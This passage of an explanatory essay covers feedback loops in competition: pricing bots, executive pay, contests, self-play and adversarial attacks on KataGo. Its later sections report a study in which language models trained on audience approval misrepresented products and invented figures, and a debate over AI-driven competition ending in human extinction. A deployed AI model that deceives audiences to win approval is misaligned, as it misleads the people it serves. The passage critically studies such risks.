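bordeebook's price = *w* × cost + (1 − *w*) × 1.270589 × profnath's price

The loop gain becomes 1.268 × (1 − *w*)². It is below one when *w* is greater than about 0.112, so a weight of just over 11% on cost is enough to stop the climb. If the cost is $30, the prices are as follows:

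| Weight on cost | Loop gain | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.268 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.10 | 1.027 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.12 | 0.982 | $381 | $430 |
| 0.20 | 0.812 | $57 | $64 |
| 0.50 | 0.317 | $33 | $36 |

At a weight of 0.12 the loop is stable, but the cheaper copy is still priced at almost 13 times what it cost the seller. The loop also multiplies mistakes. A seller who overestimates the cost by $1 and passes the figure to both programs adds nearly $13 to the price at a weight of 0.12, and about $2 at 0.20. Prices also settle slowly near the boundary of stability, taking about 39 rounds to halve their distance from the final price at 0.12, compared with three or four at 0.20. A stable loop can therefore still produce inaccurate prices, and accuracy requires a gain well below one.

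The repair also requires a cost that is fixed independently of the sellers' prices. If Eisen guessed right about bordeebook, its cost was whatever profnath charged, so its rule was already an ordinary markup on cost. In that case, only profnath could have tied the prices to something outside the loop. One seller can do this alone if it gives its fixed cost a weight of more than 0.212. At a weight of 0.5, profnath would have charged about $41 and bordeebook $52.

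Eisen said the programs lacked a sanity check on their prices, and the simplest such check is a ceiling. With a limit of $200, bordeebook's price would have climbed from $134.97 to the limit in two rounds and stayed there, while profnath's would have stayed at $199.66. That is far better than $23 million, but a ceiling only sets where the runaway stops, whereas a weight on cost changes where the loop settles. With the ceiling, the price would have been the same whether the book cost $30 or $3, and it would have climbed back after any reset. The guessers who ended up at 100 were in the same position, since that number came from the experimenter's choice of range.

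### Drift when the gain is exactly one

A loop with a gain of exactly one and nothing added can settle at any level. In the guessing game, when *p* is one, any number is an equilibrium as long as everyone chooses it. Nagel ran no sessions of this version. She traced it to John Maynard Keynes's newspaper competition, in which readers try to pick the face closest to the average preference of all readers.

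Small errors accumulate in such a loop because nothing corrects them. Suppose two neighbours take turns matching each other's room temperature, and each copy has a random error of about 0.1°C. The errors partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting temperature grows with the square root of the number of copies, reaching 1°C after 100 copies and 10°C after 10,000. The two rooms stay within a fraction of a degree of each other, so neither neighbour can detect the drift by comparing rooms. AI developers who promised only to match each other's precautions would have the same difficulty detecting drift.

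The problem extends to any network whose members measure only differences. Suppose each agent *i* adjusts its value towards the values of the agents it refers to:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much attention agent *i* gives to agent *j*. Adding 5 to everybody's value leaves every difference the same, so no agent responds. The agents can remove their disagreements, but a shift they all share persists. In matrix form, the equation is d*x*/d*t* = −*Lx*, where *L* is the network's *Laplacian*. Each row of *L* adds up to zero, so a shared shift doesn't change *Lx*.

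Holding one agent at a fixed value removes the drift, provided that a chain of references leads from every other agent to that one. Once the others settle, each has a value equal to the weighted average of its references' values. If an agent has the highest value, all its references must share that value, and so must their references, along the chain to the fixed agent. The highest value is therefore the fixed one. The same argument applies to the lowest value, so every agent agrees with the fixed agent. Deleting the fixed agent's row and column from *L* gives the *grounded Laplacian*. Unlike *L*, it has an inverse, so the equations have exactly one solution.

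In models of how opinions spread, the fixed agent is a *stubborn agent*, one that influences others but never changes its own opinion. A single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone in a connected group to its view, whether or not that view is correct. If two stubborn agents disagree, everyone else ends up somewhere between them. A fixed agent's influence may also take a long time to spread. In a line of agents who each refer to their immediate neighbours, with one end fixed, doubling the length of the line makes settling take about four times as long.

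### Executive pay

Boards of large American companies usually set a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at peer companies, and typically aim for the median. If every board did only this, the loop gain would be one, and pay would have no particular level to settle at.

But boards also choose the peers, and they tend to choose ones that pay well. In *Peer group comparisons and pay spillovers in the CEO labor market*, Boone and Paz (2023) studied about 1,000 companies a year from 2006 to 2023. They compared the peers each company named with those predicted from its industry, size and similar facts. In every year, the median company's chosen peers paid more than the predicted ones.

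Pay at similar companies often rises together for reasons other than benchmarking, such as a boom in their industry. To isolate the effect of benchmarking, Boone and Paz looked at the part of peers' pay that came from those peers' own choice of generous comparison groups. When those choices raised peers' average pay by 10%, pay at the company that used them as a benchmark rose by between 5.1% and 8.8%. Inflated benchmarks at peers the company had named affected its pay more than three times as much as those at similar companies it had not named. Well-governed companies that had not inflated their own peer groups were affected too.

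These estimates suggest a loop gain of between 0.5 and 0.9, so benchmarking alone should not make pay run away, but it can still greatly amplify other pressures. If something outside the loop leads every board to raise pay by 1%, the final rise is about 2% with a gain of 0.51 and more than 8% with a gain of 0.88. The lower estimate comes from year-to-year changes, which may miss effects that take longer to spread.

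Jochem, Ormazabal and Rajamani (2020), in *Why Have CEO Pay Levels Become Less Diverse?*, found that the variation in chief executives' pay across companies has fallen by almost 40% since 2007, even though average pay has risen over the long run. They attribute this to companies increasingly using the peers closest to them in industry and size, which produces clusters of companies that benchmark against each other and converge on a shared median. They found no such fall among private American companies or public companies abroad, where the American rule requiring companies to disclose their peers matters less. In a loop with a gain near one, gaps would similarly close quickly, while little would hold the common level in place.

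Researchers dispute how much of the long rise in executive pay comes from benchmarking. DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky (2010), in *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay*, simulated pay from 1993 to 2005 with limits on the raises of "leapfroggers", chief executives who jumped to the top of their peer group. The mildest limit made exceptions for good performance and new appointments, and applied to only about 5% of chief executives a year. It still slowed the growth of average pay considerably, because each large raise also lifts the benchmark for others. Across all versions, limiting leapfroggers removed up to half of the growth. The share depends on the simulation's assumptions, including who was in each peer group, which companies did not yet have to disclose.

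The main rival explanation is that companies grew, and a talented chief executive is worth more to a larger company. The economists Gabaix and Landier argued in 2008 that company size could explain the whole rise in pay since 1992. Bebchuk and Grinstein had attributed about half of the rise to size, as did a later replication of Gabaix and Landier's study with a revised sample. *The Dynamics of Compensation Peer Benchmarking* (2012) describes research suggesting that tax and disclosure rules from the early 1990s also contributed.

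Researchers also disagree about why boards choose highly paid peers. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012) found that the choice mostly rewards talent that outsiders cannot observe, and is not mainly self-serving. Boone and Paz reply that the motive makes no difference to the other companies, because a deserved raise lifts their benchmark as much as an undeserved one. Benchmarking could also amplify upward pressure on pay that comes from growth in company size.

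### When responses are not straight lines

One objection is that all these formulas assume straight-line responses, and real agents rarely respond that way. A country facing twice as many missiles may not want exactly twice as many of its own, and no seller can raise prices forever.

When responses are curved, the loop gain is the product of their slopes at a particular point, and it applies only near that point. A curved loop can therefore have several resting points with different gains. Suppose two countries each want 100*y*²/(*y*² + 1,600) missiles when the other has *y*. A country facing 10 missiles wants about 6, and one facing 30 wants 36. They are at rest when both have 0, 20 or 80 missiles. The loop gain at 20 is 2.56, so if they are disturbed they move away from that point, up to 80 or down to 0. At 80 the gain is only 0.16, so the race stops there.

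In a straight-line race with a gain below one, a treaty that cuts arms has no lasting effect unless it also changes how the countries respond, because they will build back up to the same level. In the curved race, a treaty that takes both countries from 80 missiles to 15 would sustain itself. Smith describes a similar argument by Brito and Intriligator, who expect several equilibria when military technology becomes more effective with scale, and who think arms control could help move countries from a high equilibrium to a low one.

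A more basic version of the objection is that people notice what is happening and change the rule. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The political scientist Dieter Senghaas went further and argued that weapons programmes follow each country's internal politics, with little reaction to the enemy. Both points weaken the case for predicting human rivalries from a fixed gain, but they apply less to software that follows a fixed formula. The two booksellers' programs followed their formulas to within a few parts in a million for more than a week, until somebody looked at the price.

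## When only rank counts

The booksellers' prices could climb without limit because each program aimed at a multiple of the other's price. When agents compete for rank, only one can come first, however hard they all try. If they all try harder, they usually finish in the same order as before. This normally limits how far the competition goes, but it also means that much of their effort makes no difference to them.

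### Prizes at work

Some employers pay by rank, for example by promoting whoever sells the most. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), Lazear and Rosen showed that if workers don't mind risk, prizes can produce the same effort as paying workers for each unit of output.

Suppose each sale is worth £10 to a firm, and making *e* sales costs a salesperson *e*²/2 pounds' worth of effort. The tenth sale costs about £10 of effort, so 10 sales are worth making and an eleventh isn't. The firm can get those 10 sales by paying £10 for each. Or it can instead offer £200 to whichever of two salespeople sells more, and nothing to the other. Suppose luck shifts the gap between them by anything from −10 to 10 sales, with every value equally likely. One more sale then raises a salesperson's chance of winning by 1/20, which adds 1/20 of £200, or £10, to their expected pay. Each salesperson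 makes 10 sales and earns £100 on average under either scheme.

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, so prizes of £250 and £50 would produce the same sales at a higher cost. If luck mattered twice as much, an extra sale would raise the chance of winning by only 1/40, and the gap would have to be £400 to produce the same sales.

Lazear and Rosen found that workers who dislike risk sometimes prefer to be paid by rank, partly because it removes the effect of luck that all the workers share. Differences in ability cause more trouble, because weaker workers try to get into firms meant for stronger ones. If the employer knows everyone's ability in advance, a handicap lets them all compete in the same firm.

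### Contests that use up the prize

The salespeople's effort is useful to their employer. In other contests, effort benefits nobody, as when companies lobby for a licence that one of them will get anyway. Economists often model these as *lottery contests*, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, as if every pound bought a raffle ticket.

A contestant who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*, where *V* is the value of the prize. It pays to keep spending until one more pound adds exactly one pound of expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all *n* contestants spend the same amount, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and so:

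*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

For a prize of £100, this gives:

| Contestants | Each spends | Total spent | Chance of winning | Expected gain each | Expected gain if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £25 | £50 | 1/2 | £25 | £50 |
| 5 | £16 | £80 | 1/5 | £4 | £20 |
| 10 | £9 | £90 | 1/10 | £1 | £10 |

Two contestants together spend half the prize, and five spend four fifths of it, but this spending doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. The total stays below the £100 prize because anyone who expected to lose money could spend nothing.

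This waste occurs without a runaway. When the rival spends *y*, the best response is √(*Vy*) − *y*. If one of two contestants raises their spending from £25 to £36, the other's best response is to cut theirs to £24, and the first's is then to cut back to £24.99. The loop gain at the resting point is zero, so the contest is as stable as a loop can be, yet the contestants together spend half the value of the prize.

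### The dollar auction

The limit depends on everyone choosing how much to spend before they have spent anything. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction without this limit, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid.

Suppose the bids stand at 60 and 55 cents. The bidder at 55 cents can drop out and lose 55 cents, or bid 65 cents, which costs 10 cents more and may win the dollar. The other bidder then faces the same choice. When the bids reach $5.00 and $4.95, both bidders are certain to lose money, but the lower bidder can still raise for only 10 cents more and may win the dollar. The $4.95 already bid doesn't affect the choice because the bidder must pay at least that much either way.

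If each bidder always tops the other by five cents, the loop gain is exactly one and each round adds 10 cents, as with the two neighbours and their thermostats. Only the bidders' budgets then limit total spending.

But those budgets can stop the auction at the first bid. In *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, O'Neill (1986) worked out what rational bidders would do if they bid in five-cent units and never raised a bid just to break even. Suppose each has exactly $2.50 and both know it.

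1. A bid of $2.50 wins, because nobody can beat it.
2. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would pay 95 cents more to reach $2.50 and win the dollar. A bidder at $1.50 or below would have to pay at least a dollar more, so it wouldn't be worth it. The first to reach $1.55 therefore wins.
3. In the same way, a bidder at 60 cents would pay 95 cents more to reach $1.55, but a bidder at 55 cents or below would not.
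4. The first bidder therefore opens at 60 cents, and the other drops out.

The budget works as a fixed reference here, but a fragile one. By the same reasoning, the right opening bid is 95 cents if both bidders have $2.85 but five cents if both have $2.90. Bidders who don't know each other's budgets can't do this calculation.

### Gambling and sabotage

Rank also changes how much risk people want to take. Suppose a contestant is 10 points behind with one round left, and luck in that round follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The contestant has a 2% chance of catching up. A riskier strategy that raises the standard deviation to 20 points increases the chance to 31%. Even if that strategy also lowers the contestant's average score by 5 points, the chance is still 23%. Someone paid by the point would then refuse that strategy, but someone who only wants to win should take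 it. The leader does best by keeping the role of luck as small as possible.

When many people compete for one prize, almost everyone is in the same position as a contestant who is behind. If 19 rivals will each score 50, a 20th contestant who also scores 50 has a 5% chance of winning the tie. A gamble with a 30% chance of scoring 60 and otherwise scoring zero averages only 18, but it wins 30% of the time.

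Rewarding rank also makes harming a rival as useful as improving. In the sales contest, spoiling one of the colleague's sales raises a salesperson's chance of winning by 1/20, the same as making an extra sale. Suppose spoiling *s* sales takes *s*² pounds' worth of effort, twice as much as making the same number. Each salesperson then makes 10 sales and spoils five of the other's, so the firm gets half the sales for the same pay. If the firm paid £10 per sale instead, each would still make 10 sales but would have no reason to interfere with the other.

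Sabotage pays just as well for anyone who maximises a difference, even without a prize for coming first.

### Firms that want to beat each other

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. They choose quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the price is 100 minus the total. If each maximises its own profit, firm 1 sells (100 − *q*₂)/2 and firm 2 sells (100 − *q*₁)/2. Both therefore sell 33.3 at a price of 33.3, and each earns about 1,111.

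Now suppose each firm wants the largest possible lead in profit. Firm 1 maximises:

(100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)(*q*₁ − *q*₂) = (100*q*₁ − *q*₁²) − (100*q*₂ − *q*₂²)

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is largest when *q*₁ is 50, whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 also sells 50, so the price and both profits fall to zero.

The table adds two goals, one friendlier than profit maximisation and one less extreme than maximising the lead. The customers' gain is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

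| Each firm maximises | Each sells | Price | Each earns | Customers gain | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two profits added together | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1 |
| Its own profit | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 | 0.25 |
| Its own profit minus half the rival's | 40 | 20 | 800 | 3,200 | 0.06 |
| Its own profit minus the rival's | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

As each firm cares more about beating the other, the loop becomes more stable and the firms earn less. Stability is therefore a poor guide to whether a relative objective serves the agents who hold it. In the first row, the firms agree on a total of 50 but nothing determines how they divide it, so their shares can drift.

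A firm can profit from spite if its rival isn't spiteful too. A firm that maximises its lead sells 50, and a rival that maximises its own profit responds by selling 25. The spiteful firm earns 1,250, more than it would by maximising profit, and the rival earns 625. An owner might therefore choose a manager who cares about beating the competition, but the plan fails if the other owner does the same.

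Firms can reach the bottom row of the table without wanting to beat anyone. In the late 1980s, Mark Schaffer showed that if firms survive according to how their profits compare with their rivals', the survivors behave as if they were maximising the difference between their own profits and their rivals'. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that firms which copy whoever earned the most, and occasionally experiment, end up at the competitive price, which is zero in this example.

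Suppose both firms sell 33.3 and one tries 40. It earns 1,067 and its rival earns 889. Both earn less than before, but the firm that switched earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it and both then earn 800. If the firm had tried 30 instead, it would have earned 1,100 and its rival 1,222, so its rival would not have copied it. Imitation therefore pushes output up until each firm sells 50.

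The firms' loss benefits their customers, who gain more than twice as much as they would under ordinary profit maximisation. But this depends on the firms competing on something customers can judge, such as price.

### Training language models to win an audience

Customers find it harder to judge whether a sales pitch is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

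A model wrote two versions of a text for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, each with a persona, who each picked a favourite. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new items, and had GPT-4o check the texts for several kinds of harm.

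These are some of the results. For sales, the last two columns show the share of pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation. For the other tasks, they show the share of texts with figures not in the source.

| Task | Model | Learned from | Win rate against original | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
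| Sales | Qwen | Choices | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | Choices | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen when it learned from choices alone. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of harm. The exception was Llama on social media, which invented fewer figures after training. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

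The study's best-known figures make the trade-off look tidier than it was, because some of them combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the 6.3-point gain had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in harm. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

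Some of the percentage rises also describe very few texts. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation means about 27 flagged pitches instead of 23. GPT-4o's count for the original model's pitches varied by more than that across three checks. The rise for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing, and the count varied little between checks. But the disinformation test only looked for numbers missing from the source, which covers a small part of what "disinformation" usually means.

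El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. The rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

People also compared the Llama sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience. However, the choices came from only 38 people, none of whom spent any money, and the significance test overstates the certainty because it treated every choice as independent.

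The study shows that training for approval can make a model less honest even when it is instructed to be truthful. It is weaker evidence about competition itself. Each model learned from comparisons between its own drafts, with no rival adapting to it, and El and Zou didn't test whether a model trained on separate scores from the same audience would learn the same tricks. Goodhart's law could explain the results, since the audience rewarded appealing claims that it couldn't check. As El and Zou note, real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims.

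### When every system serves its owner

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) argued that competitive pressure could cause a catastrophe even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, whichever companies or systems took part. In one of his stories, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are helping people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. In a second version, engineering is automated before management, and the ending is the same.

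Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from human comparisons, objected that the companies in this story are not serving their owners, because a loyal automated chief executive would explain the danger to the board and ask for help avoiding it. Critch replied that the board would already have told the system to stop consulting it, because meetings slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to agree. Christiano considers a system misaligned, in a standard way, if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving away from what they really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks competition could weaken it through many small concessions that each owner accepts.

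They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that the person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by about 31%. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take a small part of such an economy, so those who paid for it would hardly fall behind.

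Critch agreed that the long-run loss is tiny, but he worried about the early years. A group that cared only about power could make one country slightly more productive, and a rival might then copy it to keep up. Each step could be too small to prompt a treaty. Christiano asked why such a group would gain influence faster than people who valued human welfare and also invested for the future. Carl Shulman added that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that loyal AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch still put the chance that a race of this kind would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more.

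The earlier example of two firms settles part of this dispute. If each firm hands its decisions to a program that faithfully maximises its profit, each earns 1,111, although both would earn 1,250 if both programs held back. Competition can therefore leave every owner worse off even when every program is loyal. Christiano agreed that a loyal system isn't automatically good at bargaining. But the owners in the example lose only 11%, and they can see the loss and try to negotiate. Critch's story works only if those who hold back lose a lot and negotiation keeps failing even when everyone's survival is at stake, and he gives less reason to expect that.

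AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* similarly objects that no known case of destructive competition has had an outcome that bad. AI could also reduce such competition, for instance by giving rivals better information about who is ahead, since they are less tempted to race when the result is clear.

Harm to outsiders is easier to show, because it doesn't require the owners to lose anything. AI Impacts gives the example of pesticide makers who use AI to find products that work better and cause harms that are harder to trace. A company that refused would lose business to one that didn't. Each system would serve its owner well, and the people who drink the contaminated water would have no part in any bargain between the companies.

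## Cycling in self-play: beating the opponent without improving

A chess program that trains against a copy of itself scores 50% whether the copies are getting better or worse. Similarly, four copies of the Big 2 program each won a quarter of their games. A win rate against an opponent that is also learning therefore does not measure how well either of them plays.

A program can beat its previous version every time without getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its last version at each step and ends where it began. So even if every version from 2 to 100 beats the one before it, version 100 may be no better than version 1. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on games being *transitive*, which means that if A beats B and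 B beats C, then A also beats C.

### Circling at rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Rock then earns *s* − *p* on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The program gradually shifts towards moves that earn more than its average score, which is always zero against a copy:

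d*r*/d*t* = *r*(*s* − *p*)

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*r* − *s*)

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*p* − *r*)

These equations are the *replicator dynamics*, which biologists use to model how the shares of competing types change in a population. If the program starts with 50% rock, paper scores highest and becomes more common. That gives scissors the advantage, and then rock again. The table shows one full cycle.

| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Score against a copy | Score against the starting strategy | Best opponent's score |
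|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 40% | 19% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 19% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 19% | 40% | 0 | −0.05 | 0.21 |

After the last row, the program returns to the strategy in the first. It beats its starting strategy for half of the cycle and loses to it for the other half, while its score against a copy of itself stays at zero. Throughout the cycle, an opponent with access to its current strategy could win between 0.13 and 0.27 per game.

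The program never reaches the game's equilibrium, an equal third of each move. The probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* grow at relative rates of *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r*, which add up to zero, so the product *rps* stays constant. The product starts at 0.031, but at equilibrium it would have to be 0.037. If the program instead learns in separate steps, multiplying each probability by an exponential of what the move earned and then rescaling them to add up to one, every step lowers the product. The strategy then spirals outwards until the program plays almost nothing but rock for a while, then almost nothing but paper, and so on.

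In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that many other games and learning rules produce the same behaviour. Their learners keep a running total of what each move would have earned and favour the moves with the highest totals. A penalty called a regulariser stops them from playing only the move with the highest total, and one choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics. When two such learners play a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves, their strategies return infinitely often to within any chosen distance of where they began, from almost every starting point.

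The proof tracks the differences between the running totals. A set of nearby starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity, like the product *rps*, stops it from escaping to infinity. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that any system with these two properties keeps returning close to where it started. When no equilibrium uses every move, the learners abandon the moves that equilibria never use and cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player makes one fixed move in it.

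### Why the average settles when the strategy does not

The program's average strategy over time approaches equal thirds, even though its current strategy never gets there. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of *r*/*p* changes at a rate equal to what rock earns minus what paper earns. The average difference in earnings over a period is therefore the total change in that logarithm divided by the length of the period. On the circle, *r*/*p* stays within fixed limits, so the average difference shrinks towards zero as the period grows. The same applies to the other pairs of moves. All three moves therefore earn the same against the opponent's long-run average strategy, which is possible only if that average is equal thirds.

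A learner's *regret* is how much more per game it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. In Mertikopoulos and colleagues' setting, regret falls in proportion to 1/*t*, whatever the opponent does. When both players' regret approaches zero in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. A program's newest version may still be as easy to beat as before, so to benefit from this the program has to play the average, for example by choosing one of its past versions at random before each game.

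### What the best opponent could win

The last column of the table is the program's *exploitability*. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines this as what the best possible opponent would earn on average, playing half its games in each seat. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 and playing equal thirds has an exploitability of 0, although each strategy averages zero against a copy of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game with equally good seats, a program with zero exploitability at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

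Exploitability depends only on the rules and on the strategy under test, so minimising it is an absolute objective, unlike beating the current opponent. But a program with low exploitability may not take advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that chooses each move at random with equal probability wins no more often against an opponent that always plays rock than against any other.

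Exploitability is also hard to measure. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates it exactly, in under two minutes, for five games with millions of possible situations, including versions of liar's dice and of noughts and crosses with hidden moves. For games as large as Go, which has around 10¹⁷² positions, researchers train an opponent to beat one particular program. The opponent's winnings give a minimum for the program's exploitability. If the opponent fails to beat the program, the program may be robust or the opponent may have been too weak.

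### Skill and cycles in the same game

Most games contain both skill and cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, in which each player has a rating and the higher-rated player wins, and a cyclic part, in which each player's advantages and disadvantages cancel out across opponents.

For example, suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. A scores 40 percentage points above even against B and 10 below even against C. A's rating is the average of these two margins and a 0 for playing itself, which is (0 + 40 − 10)/3, or 10. The same calculation gives B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −10.

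| Match | Points above 50% | Due to the difference in ratings | Due to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +40 | +10 | +30 |
| B against C | +40 | +10 | +30 |
| C against A | +10 | −20 | +30 |

C has the lowest rating but still beats A, who has the highest. Training against B would teach a program to play more like A, and training against A would teach it to play more like C. The ratings also depend on who takes part. Without B, C would look better than A, and the results would not show the cycle.

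In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that in the games people enjoy, cycling is greatest at middling levels of skill. They described these games as shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling as the width. There are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but a huge number of ways to be mediocre, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

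Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early stones on one half of the board to spell out an identification number, then reads its opponent's number and plays to win or lose according to a table. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including enormous cycles. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that a learning program would meet such cycles. The researchers therefore also sampled about 1,000 computer players for each of several real games, varying how far the players looked ahead and their random choices. Cycling was most extensive among players of middling skill and decreased towards the top.

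This helps explain why self-play worked so well in chess and Go. If most of the difference between strong players is skill, a program that learns to beat its current self will usually beat its earlier selves too. Both players also see the whole board, so every position has a best move that does not depend on how often the player makes it. In poker or rock-paper-scissors, a good move becomes a bad one if the opponent can predict it. Chess and Go programs also search ahead during training and learn to imitate the result, which pushes them towards moves that work against strong replies.

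### Beating superhuman Go programs

The spinning top narrows at high skill, which suggests that a superhuman program should have few weaknesses that a bad player could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced older, weaker versions of KataGo, then the newest version with increasing amounts of search.

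Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary exploits a deeper weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary still loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games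 against a top-ranked KataGo bot under standard conditions. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched just 32 positions per move, but the adversary began to win again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently.

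| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Ring adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
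| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries from the May 2023 row onwards had extra training against the program they faced or a close relative. The defences made attacks harder. Against the defender from the nine rounds, an adversary not used in those rounds won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. None of the defences removed the weakness, even in the newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested.

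These results show a cycle at the top of the game: KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. They don't necessarily contradict Czarnecki and colleagues, who sampled ordinary search programs with different settings, none of them trained to beat one particular opponent.

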